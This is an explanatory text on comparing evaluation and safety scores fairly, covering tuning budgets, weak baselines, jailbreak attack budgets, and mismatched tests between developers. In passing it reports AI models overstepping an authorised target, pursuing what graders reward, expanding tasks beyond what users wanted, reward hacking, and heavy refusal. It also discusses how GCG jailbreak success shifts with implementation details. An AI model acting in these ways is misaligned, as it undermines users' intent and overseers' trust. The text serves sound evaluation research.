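Retesting removes the 2.5 points that came from luck in the original test. The remaining 5.6 points are a real difference between the two models, but not between the methods, because 50 tries with the baseline would have found an equally good model. A company can therefore rely on the retest to choose which of the two models to release, but the retest doesn't support a researcher's claim that the new method is safer.

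### Expected best score for a given budget

*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposes reporting how the expected best score grows with the number of configurations tried. Later papers call this a tuning curve. A team can compute it without new experiments if it chose its configurations at random and kept all the scores.

In one example, researchers tried 50 configurations each of a small neural network and logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on a task that sorts film reviews into five grades. The neural network's best accuracy was 40.5%, compared with 39.8% for logistic regression. But with fewer than ten configurations, logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy, so which model is better depends on how much tuning the user can do.

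To estimate the curve from $B$ tried configurations, sort their scores from lowest to highest as $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_B$, where higher is better. The expected best of $n$ configurations is

$$\hat U_n = \sum_{j=n}^{B} w_j\, s_j, \qquad w_j = \binom{j-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{B}{n}.$$

The weight $w_j$ is the chance that $s_j$ is the best of $n$ randomly selected scores. If three configurations score 60, 70 and 80, the best of two is 80 in two of the three pairs and 70 in the other, so the estimate is 76.7. When every score is 0 or 1, this estimator is the unbiased estimator for the any-of-k rate.

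This version comes from *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* by Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), who prove that the 2019 formula, like the shortcut for any-of-k rates, is too low on average. In the same example, the 2019 formula gives 74.4. In one of their simulations with 25 configurations per model, the average estimate put the wrong model ahead.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) reply in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* that the unbiased formula is noisier. When they compared two text classifiers using 15 to 30 configurations each, the unbiased formula led to the wrong choice of classifier more often than the biased formula did. However, both classifiers had the same number of configurations, so much of the bias could cancel. If one arm has 10 configurations and the other has 50, the biased formula understates the first arm more,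 so the unbiased formula is safer.

Either estimate can be very uncertain. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) drew two samples of 25 configurations from the same search results and got contradictory answers about whether one text classifier ever beats another. They show how to calculate confidence bands for the whole curve. With 48 configurations each, the 80% bands for the language model DeBERTaV3 and its predecessor did not overlap, which is strong evidence that the newer model is better at every budget. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) extends the curve beyond the configurations tried, but it assumes a particular shape for the scores near the best settings.

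Tuning curves allow a comparison at a common budget, just as any-of-k rates do at a common $k$. In the example with 50 configurations against one, the common budget is one configuration, so the new method's score is the average over all 50, or 20%, and the false gap disappears. This can be unfair to the new method, though, because other people have often tuned a baseline's default settings for years.

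*Show Your Work* points out that if the method with the smaller tuning budget wins, more tuning would only increase its lead. If the method with the larger budget wins, its win could be due to the method, the budget or both. Only 10% of the 50 language-processing papers from 2018 checked in *Show Your Work* gave the number of configurations tried, so readers often couldn't tell which case applied.

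### Seven papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning

A model also needs suitable test settings when it is tested before training as a baseline. In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published an essay on seven popular papers that claimed to improve the reasoning of language models through reinforcement learning. They compared each paper's baseline score with scores for the same model from its developer or from a standardised evaluation. Most of the papers reported a baseline well below the outside scores. In several, even the score reported for the trained model was lower than the outside score for the baseline.

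The essay suggests several possible causes, including an unsuitable temperature, a low limit on answer length, a prompt format the model handled badly and software that failed to find the answer in the text. Training may teach a model to cope with these conditions without making it better at mathematics. Some of the outside scores came from prompts that included worked examples, which the trained models did not always get. Chandak and colleagues concede that this comparison is not entirely fair, but argue that training for better reasoning should improve scores more than adding a few examples to the prompt does.

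Their first case is *Spurious Rewards*, in which Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose substantially even when the training rewarded random or incorrect answers. The paper reported a score of about 49% for the untrained model, which scored 64.3% in the standardised evaluation. The table shows how much the apparent gain from training would shrink if a better test raised the baseline by 15 points but left the trained model's score unchanged.

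| What the training rewarded | Reported gain | Gain if only the baseline rises by 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 points | 13.8 points |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 points | 9.6 points |
| Random answers | 21.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Correct format | 16.4 points | 1.4 points |

A reader who checked the figures raised two objections in the comments on the essay. One was that 49% was believable, because the developer's paper gave the untrained model only 55.4%, even with four worked examples. The essayists replied that 55.4% was the score on the full MATH test, whereas *Spurious Rewards* used MATH-500, on which two other papers had found 64.8% and 63.6%.

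This reply explains why the scores are not directly comparable, but the choice of problems probably does not account for the whole gap between 55.4% and 64.3%. If MATH-500 is a random sample of the full test, the standard error of a score on it is about 2.2 points, and the gap is about four times that. Differences in prompts or answer checking probably explain part of it.

The more serious objection was that a better test might add 15 points to the scores of both the untrained and the trained model, in which case the reported gains would be correct. To find out, someone would have to run both models through the same test. The authors agreed that this would be ideal but said that, as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released. They maintained that if better test settings alone can raise the score, it is unclear whether the training improved reasoning.

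The reader concluded only that the seven papers gave insufficient evidence for their claims, and the essay does not show that the claims were false. When the essay places a trained model below its baseline, the two scores come from different tests, which is the same kind of mismatch it criticises. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes the essay as an attempted replication that failed to find improvements, but Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not rerun any of the models.

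### Tests of both arms

The standardised score of 64.3% comes from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which put trained and untrained models through the same evaluation, though mostly for other training methods. The table shows its results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and three versions of that model trained with reinforcement learning. AIME is a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year.

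| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3% | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9% | 22.7% | 10.7% |
| LIMR | 76.5% | 30.7% | 7.8% |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4% | 28.0% | 8.8% |

All three methods raised the MATH-500 score by 12 to 15 points over a properly tested baseline, so reinforcement learning can produce real gains on this test. The gains on AIME 2024 mostly did not carry over to the 2025 problems, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting.

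The results were weaker for models that had already learned to reason by training on another model's answers. The OpenRS paper had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests over one such model, but the standardised evaluation found no significant improvement. Only one method, DeepScaleR, produced robust gains across the benchmarks.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the training from *Spurious Rewards* in *Reasoning or Memorization?* and came closer to settling the dispute over it. They found that the chat template, the standard markup that separates a user's message from the model's answer, sharply lowered the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent gain came from the model learning to work with the template, after which it scored about as well with the template as the untrained model had without it. On this evidence, a better test would have raised the untrained model's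 score more than the trained model's.

They also found that the model had probably seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards led to steady improvement. The surprising result therefore seems to have come from both an unsuitable prompt format and memorised problems. A better-prompted baseline would correct only for the format.

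Models that give identical answers can get different scores, depending on how the scoring software finds the answers. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, studied models trained on mathematics and tested on multiple-choice questions about other subjects. The untrained models usually wrote something like "The correct answer is B", while the trained ones more often put the letter in a special box. Some scoring programs look only in the box, so they count correct answers from the untrained models as wrong.

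Lyu rescored the saved answers with a program that accepts both forms and applies the same rules to both models. On 500 science questions, the gain from training fell from 30.6 points to 9.8. Across four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, 82% of the gain was due to the answer format. The share was 77% when language models read the answers independently.

On the same 500 questions, the gain was only 1.0 point when scored with a third program, which also looks for letters in the text, and a fourth program gave a loss of 1.8 points. Using the same program for both arms can therefore still skew the comparison if it reads one arm's answers more reliably. Lyu recommends reporting how often the program finds any answer in the baseline's outputs, and rescoring the saved outputs with a second program.

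The 82% does not apply to reinforcement learning in general. For one pair of 32-billion-parameter models, the share was about 2%, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The share was also close to zero on MATH-500 with scoring programs that read only boxed answers, because both the trained and untrained models nearly always boxed their answers there. Lyu chose the prompts and scoring programs, so the result does not estimate the error in any published score.

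### Weak baselines in other fields

Differential equations describe how quantities such as the speed of a fluid change in space and time. Researchers have trained neural networks to solve them faster than standard numerical methods. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 76 papers that claimed to have done this for fluid-related equations. They judged that 60 (79%) used a weak baseline.

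McGreivy and Hakim required each comparison to match either the accuracy or the running time of the two methods, and to use a standard method that is efficient for the problem. Matching matters because a numerical method can run faster if it calculates a less accurate solution. If researchers compare a fast, rough neural network with a slow, precise numerical method, much of the apparent speedup may come from the difference in accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim note that even comparing a method with itself at different accuracies, in effect an A/A test, could show a false speedup of orders of magnitude.

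They then repeated the comparisons from ten papers with stronger baselines. In nine cases, the stronger baseline was at least 100 times faster than the original, and in seven it beat the neural network. These were mostly prominent papers on simpler problems, so the proportions may differ for other papers. The review also depends on the reviewers' judgement of which numerical methods are efficient, although they gave papers the benefit of the doubt when unsure.

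Several papers claimed that a new optimizer trained language models about twice as fast as AdamW, which they ran with a common recipe. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. At that size, tuning AdamW could therefore produce a gain as large as the one claimed for the new optimizers.

A new method can still outperform a well-tuned baseline. Using the tuned AdamW baseline from that study, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* reports a speedup of 20 to 30% for its own method on models with 1.2 billion parameters. The advantage grew with longer training. The tuned baseline makes this smaller gain more convincing than the earlier claims of a twofold speedup.

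### Attack budgets and implementation details

In tests of jailbreaks, the baseline is often an older attack. Beyer and colleagues observe that most papers report an attack at only one budget, usually the one that gives the highest success rate their resources allow, and don't show how success changes with effort. For example, researchers usually run GCG with its large default number of steps, which makes it look inefficient even though it can reach substantial success rates with far fewer.

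Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at either the same budget or the same success rate. If one attack succeeds on 60% of requests after 1,000 queries and another on 70% after 10,000, we can't tell from these figures which is better. Researchers could run both for 1,000 queries, or count how many queries each needs to reach 60%. If the second attack had succeeded on only 50% after 10,000 queries, the first would be better on both measures, and researchers wouldn't need to match either one.

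Researchers testing a new defence may overstate its benefit if they carefully tune an attack against the undefended model and then reuse the same settings against the defended one. Equal effort means tuning the attack separately against each model.

The same attack with the same nominal budget can produce different scores. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct several times with small changes to the software. The first row of the table is their reference version.

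| Change from the reference version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Different standard version of the chat template | 85% |
| Filter from a widely used GCG program | 78% |
| Non-ASCII characters allowed in the attack | 73% |
| Model weights stored with lower precision | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

Success rates for the versions with a system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) range from 71% to 85%. Beyer and colleagues consider all the versions reasonable attempts by a researcher. If one team tested an undefended model with the 85% version and another tested a useless defence with the 71% version, the defence would appear to cut the success rate by 14 percentage points. The published table has no error bars, so some of this range may be noise.

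Dropping the system message lowers the rate by 30 points from the reference version. A defence tested without the system message could therefore look very effective next to a baseline tested with it. Such differences are especially likely when the two scores come from different developers.

### Identical settings or equal effort

Researchers disagree about whether a fair comparison should use the same settings for every arm or tune each arm separately with equal effort. Using the same settings takes little compute and is easy to check. It also gives researchers less room to favour their own method, because nobody picks the best of many noisy results. If the arms differ in only one way, any systematic gap between them under those settings must come from that difference.

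Shared settings may suit one arm better than the other. Wen and colleagues found that the optimizer Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW works best with about 0.1. Weight decay shrinks the model's weights during training, and using either value for both optimizers would handicap one of them. Similarly, the chat template in the reinforcement learning studies lowers the scores of some untrained models but helps models trained to use it.

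Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the temperature and top-p separately for each model, then keeping them fixed across tasks. On small tests, choosing the settings with the best score can overstate performance because scores vary between runs. On AIME 2024, one small model's scores had a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs. If researchers try 11 temperatures once each and keep the best score, that score will be about 8 points too high on average, even if temperature has no effect. Averaging ten runs per temperature reduces the excess to 2.5 points, and reporting the score from new runs at the chosen temperature removes it.

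Equal effort is also hard to define. Fifty configurations of a large model take more computing time than fifty of a small one, so a team might match computing time instead. *Show Your Work* adds that an equal number of tries may also be unfair, because researchers know from experience which settings are worth trying for a familiar method. The paper says there is probably no simple way to make a comparison fair, and concentrates on reporting what each arm received.

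Careful studies can still disagree about which optimizer is better. Wen and colleagues found that Muon beat Mars, while a benchmark by Semenov and colleagues found the reverse. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. Their batches had at least 400,000 tokens, while the batches in the other team's most thoroughly tuned experiments had 100,000 or fewer. Each ranking may be right for the batch sizes it was tested on.

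The choice between equal tuning effort and identical settings depends on the claim. Equal effort suits a claim that one training method is better than another, because people who adopt a method will normally tune it. Identical settings suit a claim about what happens when users switch models and change nothing else. When resources allow, researchers can test both arms with the settings tuned for one arm, then test both again with the settings tuned for the other. If the gap has the same sign in both tests, its direction does not depend on which of the two settings they used.

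In safety tests, researchers must also decide what counts as the best settings. Tuning a model's temperature for the lowest rate of harmful answers could select a setting at which it writes nonsense. Unless the claim concerns an attacker who controls the settings, it makes more sense to choose the settings at which each model performs best on ordinary tasks, and then measure its rate of harmful answers.

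## Comparing safety scores from different developers and evaluators

When two developers each test their own model, every part of the method can differ at once. A single difference can reverse a ranking, as happened on ARC-AGI-3, a test of ability rather than safety in which a model plays puzzle games and has to work out the rules itself. The nonprofit ARC Prize connects every model to the games through the same software, which it calls the standard harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the resulting scores. The table compares them with the figures in ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model.

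| Model | Score on ARC Prize's list | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 97.5% | 49.8% |

A second setup, the provider adapter, produced the listed scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and probably Fable's too. It uses memory features that each developer built for its own models. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable by 2.3 points on the list, but Fable leads by 10.9 points with the standard harness. (The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported 79% for Fable in November, which gives the same order.) Taking one score from each column could put GPT-6.2 Astra ahead by 18.8 points or Fable ahead by 27.4.

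With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the older parts of a long game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that the adapter's effect on an earlier model depended on reasoning effort. The adapter raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6% at the highest effort and from 17.5% to 98.0% at low effort, so adding a fixed number of points does not convert one kind of score into the other. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra also scored higher with no reasoning (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%). This may be chance, because ARC Prize uses a single run for each score.

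The two setups grew out of a dispute. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that this score understated the model's ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. It remained disputed whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked some features. If it had, the same procedure could have handicapped one company more than another. Since September, ARC Prize has reported both kinds of score.

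This is the earlier choice between identical settings and equal effort, and the right option again depends on the claim. The standard harness suits claims about how models compare with the same minimal interface, while the adapter suits claims about what a model can do with its developer's tools. A safety team that wants to know whether a model could carry out a long cyberattack needs to test it with the adapter, because an attacker can switch on the same features.

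### Attack scores in system cards

Developers publish most of their safety results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 system and model cards and found little evidence comparing models directly. Developers often run different tests, and when they report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools, subsets of tasks or levels of reasoning effort.

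Many developers report the success rate of attacks in some form. VentureBeat compared the published figures for several models from 2024 and 2025, some from system cards and others from outside testers.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's attacks on AI agents | 1, 10 and 100 | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Adaptive attacks on a model operating a computer | 200 | 0% |
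| GPT-5 | Tests by SPLX and NeuralTrust, before OpenAI's fixes | 1 | 89% |
| GPT-5 | Fujitsu's tests with hidden malicious instructions | Not given | About 20% |
| o1 | Requests for malicious code | 1 | 5% |

One row of VentureBeat's table lists attack success rates for single attempts on coding: 4.7% for Opus 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 5% for o1. The number of attempts is the same, but the attacks and testers differ. The 84-point gap between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could come from the models, the attacks, the judges or any combination of them. VentureBeat acknowledges that such differences make direct comparison difficult.

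The 4.7% may not concern coding. VentureBeat attributes it to coding environments in one passage and to Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, in another. The article also says that Opus 4.5 resisted attacks on coding about seven times better than Sonnet 4.5, which attackers broke 70% of the time. A sevenfold improvement would give 10%, which matches none of the three figures for Opus 4.5, so those figures more likely come from Agent Red Teaming.

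On that benchmark, VentureBeat gives single-attempt rates of 4.7% for Opus 4.5, 12.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 21.9% for GPT-5.1. These rates are much closer to a like-for-like comparison. Comparing Opus 4.5 after ten attempts with GPT-5.1 after one would make Opus 4.5 look about one and a half times as vulnerable, although its single-attempt rate is about a fifth of GPT-5.1's.

The three figures also give a real example in which readers could not have calculated the any-of-k rate from the single-attempt rate. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, attackers would succeed 38% of the time within 10 attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63.0%, so some targets must have been much harder to break than others, or later attempts must have added little to earlier ones.

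A model's name doesn't fully identify the condition being compared either, so readers also need the test date. According to VentureBeat, the 89% success rate against GPT-5 fell below 1% within two weeks as OpenAI issued fixes. A rival that tested GPT-5 in the first week would reach the opposite conclusion from one that tested it in the third.

### Safeguards and the meaning of "alignment"

Companies often add safeguards around a model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests before they reach it. A test of the released product measures the model and these safeguards together. Testing the model without them comes closer to measuring the effect of its training.

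OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The announcement does not make clear whether GPT-6 Astra also ran without safeguards. If it ran with them, they could account for some of the drop. For example, safeguards that stopped 95% of violations would by themselves lower the rate from 48% to 2.4%, and a test with 50 cases would then show no violations about 30% of the time.

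Two evaluators can also use the same word for different estimands. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis on the GDPx benchmark, where GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% for alignment and the previous best model, Fable 5.2, scored 9.3%. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which GPT-6.2 Astra asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz still considers the model "pretty misaligned", because it pursues what an automated grader would reward and expands tasks beyond what the user wanted.

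A third result comes from the reward hacking test in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. A model can avoid outright cheating in these scenarios and still misread what users want in long projects, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Mowshowitz's view. Mowshowitz's judgement also rests partly on users' reactions, which aren't a random sample of the model's work. The three results aren't interchangeable, so anyone claiming that one model is "more aligned" than a rival has to specify which behaviour they mean.

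### Putting several models through several tests

Suppose developers A and B each have a model and a test. The score of model $m$ on test $t$ is roughly

$$S_{mt} = \theta_m + b_t + c_{mt},$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's true failure rate, $b_t$ is how much the test raises or lowers the scores of all models, and $c_{mt}$ is an extra effect of that test on that model. In this invented example, both models have the same true rate of 8%.

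| | A's test | B's test |
|---|---|---|
| A's model | 4% | 12% |
| B's model | 10% | 6% |

The system cards contain only the 4% and the 6%, so A's model looks safer by two points. The gap comes from B's harsher test, which has an average score of 9%, compared with 7% for A's.

Running both models through one test removes the difference in harshness between tests, but it can make the comparison worse. Each developer has trained its model against the kinds of failure its own test covers, so each model does three points better than expected on its own developer's test and three points worse on the other. A's model leads by six points on A's test and trails by six on B's. Averaging over both tests gives 8% for each model, which is correct here only because both models get the same advantage from their own developer's test.

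In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried an exchange of this kind. Each ran some of its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside their models so that these would not interrupt the tests. In each half of the exchange, one team therefore applied its prompts and grading methods to models from both companies.

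Each team still knew its own models better than the other's, and OpenAI cautioned that it was not aiming for an exact like-for-like comparison. The two companies also tested partly different behaviours, so their results cannot fill in a table like the one above, and an average of the two companies' results would have no clear meaning. Refusals also made the scores harder to compare. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. A model that declines most questions makes few errors per question asked, even if many of the answers it does give are wrong.

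Government institutes have addressed the problem by having several testers evaluate the same model. If the testers also run what should be the same test, the comparison is an A/A test of the testers. In November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, hallucination (stating invented facts) and multilingual ability. They reported that small differences in method could affect the results.

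Later exercises involved more countries. One tested two open models on the same prompts in ten languages, and people checked an automated judge's verdicts. This fixed the models and the content of the requests, but translation quality and the judge's reliability could still differ between languages. Another exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. Agents are harder to test under the same conditions because their scores also depend on the tools and software around them, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show.

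Joint exercises help find faults in the measurement, but they covered few models, so they can't rank the products that people choose between. Outsiders also can't compare an evaluator's results with the developers' own unless the evaluator names the models. *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, notes that the UK institute once published results for five models without naming them.

The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes robustness assessments, in which outside evaluators choose their own methods to find out whether a developer's safety conclusion still holds. This can expose a weakness in the developer's test that repeating it exactly would miss. But if a developer reports 2% and an evaluator using different prompts reports 10%, both scores may be accurate for their own prompts, so the gap doesn't show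 that the developer measured incorrectly.

### Common tests for many models

A more direct solution is for one organisation to run the same tests on many companies' models. HELM Safety, which researchers at Stanford University launched in 2024, did this with five public benchmarks and 24 models. The benchmarks covered violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception.

The project's survey of earlier results shows why this was necessary. Developers or the benchmarks' creators had published full evaluations for only 17 of the 120 possible combinations of 24 models and five benchmarks. On HarmBench, the only full results were for three OpenAI models. Only Anthropic's models had full results on a set of attacks from Anthropic's own red team. A reader could therefore find safety scores from both companies but had few tests on which to compare them.

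Giving every model the same prompts solves this problem, but the benchmarks have other limits. Their prompts are public, so more of them may have leaked into some developers' training data than into others'. One of the five benchmarks has only 100 prompts. By the rule of three, a model that handles all 100 safely could still fail on up to about 3% of similar prompts, so the benchmark can't distinguish between two very safe models.

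Gray Swan keeps the prompts for its Frontier Hazard Tracker private to reduce leakage. In early December 2026, the tracker had reports on 78 models and 17 benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks measure how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons, and each covers 54 models. The table gives results for three models from November on these two benchmarks and on the tracker's reward hacking test.

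| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

These figures are better evidence about the models' relative safety than figures from separate system cards because the prompts and the number of attempts are the same. The models rank in the same order in all three columns. However, Astra and Sol differ by only 0.9 points on chemical misuse, and whether that difference exceeds chance depends on the number of prompts and the variation between them.

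Private prompts also have drawbacks. Outside researchers can't check whether answering them would really be harmful, the way Chouldechova and colleagues checked the prompts on political activities. The prompts also don't stay completely private, because a tester has to send them to a company's servers to test a proprietary model. ARC Prize calls its own test set "semi-private" for this reason and requires companies not to keep the data. Developers may also have trained their models on attacks similar to Gray Swan's, since Gray Swan also tests models for system cards. This could favour some developers over others even if none of them had seen the tracker's prompts.

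Even one organisation can use "attempt" to mean different things. Gray Swan also runs public competitions to break models, where each user message counts as an attempt, while the misuse benchmarks include attacks that take several messages. Suppose people hold 1,000 conversations with a model, each containing 20 user messages, and 100 of the conversations end in one successful attack. The success rate is 10% per conversation but 0.5% per message. For this reason, and because the topics differ, the lowest rate in the November competition, 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra, is not comparable with the 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical misuse.

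### Filters around some models but not others

On 1 December 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched an index that combines five evaluations. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index covers harms nearly everyone condemns, such as help with mass-casualty weapons, and leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. A high score is therefore evidence about a narrow set of harms, not about safety in general.

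The index tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, which may include filters. It tests open-weight models on local computers without separate safety classifiers. Suppose the same model is available both ways and refuses 80% of harmful requests by itself. If a filter in the developer's service blocks three quarters of the remaining requests, the model scores 95% through the service and 80% on a local computer. The 15-point gap in this A/A comparison comes entirely from the filter.

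Artificial Analysis chose this design to simulate what a motivated person could get from each model. The difference suits that purpose, because someone who downloads an open model can run it without a filter but can't remove one from a company's servers. The scores are less suitable for deciding which developer trained its model better. They can also understate the safety of an open model inside a product whose operator has added a filter. Artificial Analysis distinguishes refusals by a company's interface from refusals by the model, which helps readers see how much of a score comes from each.

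The index also counts how often models answer harmless requests, and combines the two rates in a mean that gives more weight to refusing harmful ones. This keeps a model that refuses everything from ranking first, but it makes the ranking depend on the weight. Suppose model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 97%. With a simple weighted average, B ranks higher if the refusal rate for harmful requests makes up less than 68% of the score, and A ranks higher if it makes up more. A hospital that needs answers to medical questions and a company that runs a chatbot for teenagers could reasonably choose different weights. If the two rates are reported separately, each can calculate its own ranking.

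## What can be concluded from a mismatched comparison

Readers who find a mismatch in a published comparison usually can't rerun either arm. The claim may still hold, because the mismatch may be too small to explain the reported gap. To check, a reader can list every difference between the two estimation procedures, work out what gap each would produce if both arms used the same model, and compare its direction and size with the reported gap.

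Suppose a paper reports that new safety training reduced harmful answers from 20% to 12%, and the methods section reveals three differences.

| Difference | Expected gap with the same model in both arms | Effect on the reported reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 500 prompts for the baseline, 200 for the new model | None | Wider error bars |
| A stricter judge for the baseline | Baseline 2 to 6 points higher | Looks larger than it is |
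| A shorter answer limit for the baseline | Baseline 1 to 5 points lower | Looks smaller than it is |

The judge inflates the reported reduction and the answer limit shrinks it, but the two effects may not cancel. If the judge adds 6 points and the limit removes only 1, the true reduction is 3 points. If the judge adds 2 and the limit removes 5, the true reduction is 11 points. The training therefore helped, sampling error aside, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. If the paper had reported a reduction of 4 points, the true effect could be anything from an increase of 1 point to a reduction of 7.

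In general, let $G$ be the reported gap and let mismatch $j$ add between $l_j$ and $u_j$ points in favour of the claim (negative if it works against it). Then

$$G-\sum_j u_j \;\le\; \text{true gap} \;\le\; G-\sum_j l_j.$$

Each further mismatch widens this range unless its size is known exactly. When mismatches interact, as when a judge's false alarms accumulate over many attempts, the reader can't simply add their effects and has to work out the joint effect instead.

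Finding the ranges is the hard part. Arithmetic gives firm limits for the number of attempts, but for a judge the reader has to rely on measurements from other studies, which may not transfer. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, found that rewording the judge's instructions moved the measured harm rate by 24 points for one model and by 2 for another. Settings that a paper doesn't report may also differ. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release.

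### Mismatches that work against the claim

Suppose a team gives attackers ten tries per request against a defended model but only one against the undefended version. Attacks succeed on 8% of requests against the defended model and 20% against the undefended one. Extra tries can't lower the success rate, so the defended model's one-try rate is at most 8%, and the defence lowers the one-try rate by at least 12 points, sampling error aside. The mismatch strengthens the evidence that the defence works, as it does when a method beats a baseline that received more tuning.

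This argument works only if we know which condition the mismatch favours, and with a difference in temperature, for example, we don't. It also can't support a claim of no difference. If both models had scored 20% and the team had called the defence useless, the defended model's ten tries could have hidden a large benefit, because its one-shot rate could be as low as 2.2%.

A mismatch that favours the claim removes some or all of the comparison's evidence for it, but the claim may still be true.

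### A worked bound on unequal attempts

Suppose a paper reports an any-of-10 rate of 40% for the baseline and a one-shot rate of 10% for the treatment. To compare the two conditions, the reader needs the baseline's one-shot rate $m$, the average of the rates $p_i$ for individual prompts.

Ten attempts at a prompt are at least as likely to produce a harmful answer as one, so $1-(1-p_i)^{10} \ge p_i$. Averaging over prompts gives the upper bound $m \le 40\%$. The baseline reaches this bound if it always fails on 40% of the prompts and never on the rest.

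The lower end follows from diminishing returns. The curve $1-(1-p)^{10}$ rises steeply at first and then flattens, and for a curve of this shape the average of the values is never more than the value at the average (Jensen's inequality). With independent attempts, therefore,

$$0.40 \le 1-(1-m)^{10}, \qquad m \ge 1-0.6^{1/10} \approx 5\%.$$

The baseline's failure rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from 5%, if it fails equally often on every prompt, to 40%. The treatment's 10% falls within that range, so we can't tell from the scores which model is safer on a single attempt. If the treatment's rate were 3%, it would be safer however the baseline's failures were spread across prompts.

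The treatment would also be safer at ten attempts, because a one-shot rate of 3% allows an any-of-10 rate of at most 26%. This ordering is guaranteed for up to 16 attempts. At 17, the treatment's rate could reach 40.4% if its failures were spread evenly, while the baseline's could still be 40% if its failures were concentrated.

Sampling error narrows the margin. With 200 prompts per arm, the 95% interval for the baseline's any-of-10 rate starts at about 33%, which lowers the bottom of its one-shot range to 4%. The interval for the treatment's 3% extends up to 6.4%, so we can't tell which condition has the higher one-shot rate. With 2,000 prompts per arm, the bottom of the baseline's range is 4.6% and the treatment's upper limit is 3.8%, which is enough to conclude that the baseline's rate is higher.

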